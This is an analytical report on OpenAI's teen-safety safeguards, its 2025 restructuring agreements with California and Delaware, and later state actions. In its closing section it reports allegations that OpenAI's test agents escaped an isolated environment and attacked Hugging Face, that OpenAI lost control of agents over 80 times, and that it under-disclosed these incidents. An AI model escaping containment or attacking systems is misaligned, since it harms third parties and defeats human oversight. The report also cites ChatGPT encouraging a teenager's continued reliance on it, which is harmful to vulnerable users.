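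OpenAI estimated that responses about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards had become 65% less common in recent use. In OpenAI's tests of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged 91% of the new model's responses acceptable, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case.

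These are large improvements, but the comparison with GPT-4o implies that nearly half the undesirable responses remained. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary use, which it did not publish, should be much lower. Clinicians also agreed on what counted as a good response only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the mental-health subject.

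OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might first suggest a crisis line and, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. In October, Common Sense Media still found weaker safeguards in long conversations. OpenAI reported that month that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

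OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further remedy, in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time if a serious risk appears in a later conversation. OpenAI said its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the starting rate. The October score was above 95% and could not have risen by half, so the new test was presumably harder, and the problem was far from solved when OpenAI began the work.

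OpenAI added under-18 rules to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the rules put teen safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage offline relationships. They also call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

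These are rules for how the model should behave, but Common Sense Media found little change in practice. When a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, the chatbot's answer included "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch.

The results on crises were mixed. In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, eating disorders or sexual roleplay. In an earlier watchdog test described by Ortutay, it often warned a supposed teenager about a danger and then provided a detailed plan. The two sets of tests used different methods, but ChatGPT seems to have become better at refusing.

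ChatGPT was less good at directing teenagers to help. Before testing, psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The table shows the share of ChatGPT's responses to those prompts that included each kind of help.

| Type of help | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Crisis line, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| Crisis line, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
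| Any professional or crisis resource, all 201 prompts | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult, all 201 prompts | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s, partly because it missed the group's 95% standard for crisis referrals. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version did not necessarily cause the decline. The group also did not measure how consistently its reviewers scored the answers. Even so, nearly a quarter of responses about suicide and self-harm did not mention a crisis line, which is worrying in a product made for teenagers. The rise in referrals to trusted adults is welcome, but some teenagers have no adult they trust.

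For adults like the man in the Connecticut case, the nearest equivalent to the parental alerts is Trusted Contact. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software and reviewers find a serious self-harm concern, OpenAI sends the contact a brief notice without a chat transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company aims to review such cases in under an hour. The feature covers self-harm, and someone with paranoid delusions may be unwilling to nominate anyone.

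Most of the favourable figures come from OpenAI itself. Meetali Jain, who leads the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, argued that nobody could hold the company to its promises if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI has since begun publishing results of under-18 tests in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Those results help outsiders judge ChatGPT's answers but do not show how many alerts fail or how many teenagers use adult settings.

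### Did the letter cause these changes?

OpenAI had decided to build parental controls before the attorneys general sent their letter. The company said it had begun work on family features earlier in 2025, and it promised the controls on the day the Raines sued, citing "recent heartbreaking cases". On 2 September it gave itself a month to launch them, and it met that deadline. There is no visible sign that the letter brought the launch forward.

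Bonta and Jennings may still have influenced the controls. They had been reviewing OpenAI's restructuring for months, and they met with its lawyers in the same week as the 2 September announcement. When OpenAI launched the controls, it named both attorneys general among the policymakers who had helped to "inform our approach". This is the best direct evidence of their influence, although OpenAI had a strong reason to credit them because it still needed their consent to the recapitalization.

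The letter could have had more effect on the measures OpenAI announced on 16 September, but other pressures had also grown by then. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. California legislators were considering bills on the subject, and the Raines' lawsuit was still under way. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) pointed out that Altman announced the age-prediction plan only hours before a congressional hearing. OpenAI has not said which of these pressures mattered most, and the timing is consistent with all of them.

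Bonta wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, but the company chose to estimate them and ask for proof only in some cases. OpenAI also had a commercial use for age prediction. When it introduced the feature in January 2026, it was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT, according to ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), and needed a way to keep that content from children.

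## What did the restructuring agreements require, and what have the states done since?

Bonta's office signed the MOU with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day. The two states agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, and in return OpenAI made 20 concessions, by Not for Private Gain's count. Most of them settle who controls the company and how its directors must make decisions, and one sentence concerns teenagers.

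### Who decides on safety?

In May 2025, Not for Private Gain asked for a certificate of incorporation that required the PBC's directors to put the mission first. OpenAI agreed to this only for "safety and security issues." On those issues, clause 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, they can balance the mission against profit.

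The MOU does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI had not published its own interpretation by September 2026, according to Not for Private Gain (2026). The definition matters for children. Suppose stricter age prediction would protect more teenagers but drive away some paying adults. If this is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the lost revenue, although they could still consider the adults' privacy, because the mission is to benefit everyone. If it is an ordinary product decision, they can count the revenue too. The wider reading, which treats it as a safety issue, seems better because clause 9 covers safety practices in "model development and deployment", and clause 12 uses almost the same words about risks to teenagers.

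Clauses 9 to 11 concern the SSC, which remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safety measures or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing these powers.

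The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

These clauses mostly preserved powers that the SSC already had. They refer to a September 2024 board resolution, which came seven months before Adam Raine died. Keeping the committee in the nonprofit was valuable, since the PBC's shareholders might have preferred a weaker one. But the committee had not prevented the failures that Bonta and Jennings described in their September 2025 letter, so the attorneys general needed a reason to expect it to do better.

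The agreement provides for regular scrutiny by the state. Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Under clause 18, senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office "timely information" about its operations.

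The MOU sets no fine for a breach, and the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear any dispute under it (clause 24). Bonta kept his other powers. Clause 23 preserves each side's rights in any other litigation, and in clause 28 the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts.

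### One sentence about teenagers

In clause 12 of the MOU, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" as it develops and deploys AI. The clause includes no specific safeguard, deadline or measure of success. OpenAI had launched parental controls four weeks earlier and had announced age prediction, but the MOU mentions neither. The company could stop alerting parents and still argue that it was complying, as long as it kept some other protection for teenagers.

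The terms on corporate control are much more exact. Clause 7 lists six actions that the PBC cannot take without the nonprofit's written approval, and clause 19 requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to changes such as a new owner for the PBC.

There is a reasonable case for not specifying the safeguards, since a list written in October 2025 would soon have been out of date and could have encouraged OpenAI to do only what was on it. But the attorneys general could have asked for results instead of features. A duty to publish how quickly alerts reach parents, or how many minors age prediction misses, would have stayed useful as ChatGPT changed, and outsiders still lack both figures.

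Children feature even less in Delaware's announcement. The Delaware Department of Justice listed eight commitments, none of which mentions children. They cover the nonprofit's control, the shared mission, safety decisions, the SSC and its chair, the nonprofit's access to the PBC's technology and staff, the second separate director, and advance notice of governance changes. According to Not for Private Gain's comparison of the two agreements, paragraph 10 of the Statement of No Objection does contain the promise about teenagers. Jennings therefore obtained the same commitment as Bonta, but her office did not present it as a main gain.

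### Did the agreements secure safety?

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". The attorneys general sought to control who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider, but left the decisions to them. This approach suits a technology that changes every few months, but only if the decision-makers are independent and well informed.

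Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

Not for Private Gain judged the outcome more favourably in November 2025, calling it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The assessment's four signatories were Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. They thought the required meetings might lead to more state oversight in practice than before, although the nonprofit now controlled less of the business.

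Their main worry was that almost the same people sat on both boards. The nonprofit also had a financial reason to favour speed, because it received 26% of the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if their value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. Clause 8 forbids directors to consider stockholders' interests when they decide on safety, but outsiders can rarely tell what a director considered. Other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

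Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 provided some evidence against Weissman's view. He said the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no resistance from the company. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, but it comes from the committee's chair, and the public does not know which models he meant or whether any of the delays concerned teenagers.

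At the same trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This appears to conflict with the agreement, which gives a committee of the nonprofit the final say on safety. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The group also rated OpenAI's compliance with each clause. In the table, "presumed compliant" means that the group saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI had complied.

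| MOU clause | Commitment | Not for Private Gain's rating, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant |
| 9 | SSC has a right of approval over safety decisions | Presumed compliant |
| 10 | SSC chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | SSC can require safety measures or halt releases | Compliant |
| 12 | OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Partially compliant |
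| 13 | PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined |
| 17 | PBC publishes a yearly report | To be determined |
| 18 | OpenAI's leaders meet the state regularly | Presumed compliant |

The group gave OpenAI only partial credit on teenagers because Florida had sued the company and experts had criticised its safeguards. Partial credit is a fair judgement of the safeguards but a doubtful reading of clause 12, because OpenAI promised only to keep taking measures, which it has done, and not that they would work. For the same reason, a state would have difficulty proving a breach.

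OpenAI met the one-year deadline for a second separate director about seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026, it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. The PBC had not published its first annual report when Not for Private Gain issued its ratings.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, gives the company less credit. It seems to come from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, because it quotes a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May 2026, the same month the coalition asked him to reassess the deal. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of its safeguards against conflicts of interest.

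The Report Card calls Christiano's appointment "the bare minimum", since just two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve only on its board. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the MOU. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras at the time of the signing. Such shareholdings strengthen the case for more directors with no stake in OpenAI's commercial partners, though they do not prove that a contract was unfair.

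The MOU protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not for Private Gain found no change to it, so the Report Card goes too far in its harshest charge, that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. The Report Card's list of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years is better supported. Because the SSC is made up of part-time directors, it depends heavily on such teams to tell it what is going wrong.

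### California's bills on chatbots and children

Bonta had also supported legislation much more specific than clause 12. AB 1064, which he endorsed in September 2025, would have barred companies, under threat of fines, from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably do certain kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October, saying that such broad restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using the technology. OpenAI signed the MOU two weeks later, and Bonta did not use it to replace the bill.

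Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 243, on the same day. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The MOU lacks concrete duties of this kind.

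OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*. But in January 2026 the company joined Common Sense Media, which had co-sponsored the bill, in backing a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The two had previously proposed rival measures. Common Sense Media (2026) said the joint version would require companies to estimate or check users' ages, ban advertising aimed at children, and submit to independent safety audits. California's attorney general would enforce it.

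The proposal would have given Bonta's office more to enforce than clause 12 does. OpenAI may have changed its mind about regulation, but it also had a practical reason to compromise, since voters might otherwise have passed a measure it had no part in shaping. The company also backed SB 1119, another California bill on the subject.

### Investigations and lawsuits by other states

Most attorneys general had no say over OpenAI's restructuring, so they relied on warnings, investigations and lawsuits. Forty-two attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025, and the next major steps came in June 2026.

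According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Florida filed its consumer-protection suit against OpenAI and Altman that month without California or Delaware. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states had asked OpenAI for information on many topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously. It did not name the states in its remarks, which leaves open whether California or Delaware was among them.

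### California's own lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over cybersecurity, not harm to children. That July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, when they escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A group of Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's reacted first, telling OpenAI in August to preserve evidence about the attack. Park's list of the states involved includes neither California nor Delaware. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

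California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it monitored them. He says the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

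The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute as the grounds for the suit, not charity law or the MOU. The MOU did not prevent the suit, because Bonta had reserved his right to bring other cases. His choice also makes sense as a matter of proof. He can show that OpenAI misled the public by comparing its published assurances with what happened, whereas proving a breach of clause 8 would require evidence that directors had considered profit when they made a safety decision.

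Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, his office still lacked a clear view of the company's most serious safety failures, despite a year of meetings and "timely information" promised under the MOU.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri disputed this account in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

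His last point has some support. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) noted that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organisations' systems. But Not for Private Gain judged OpenAI's incident the most serious of these, and if Bonta can prove that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, other companies' similar problems do not excuse it.

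Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the nonprofit and one by the PBC, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted the people misled instead. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, although money taken from the nonprofit would come out of the charitable assets his office is supposed to protect. Court orders could therefore matter more than the penalties. Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, whereas the MOU left such decisions to the company's directors and the SSC.
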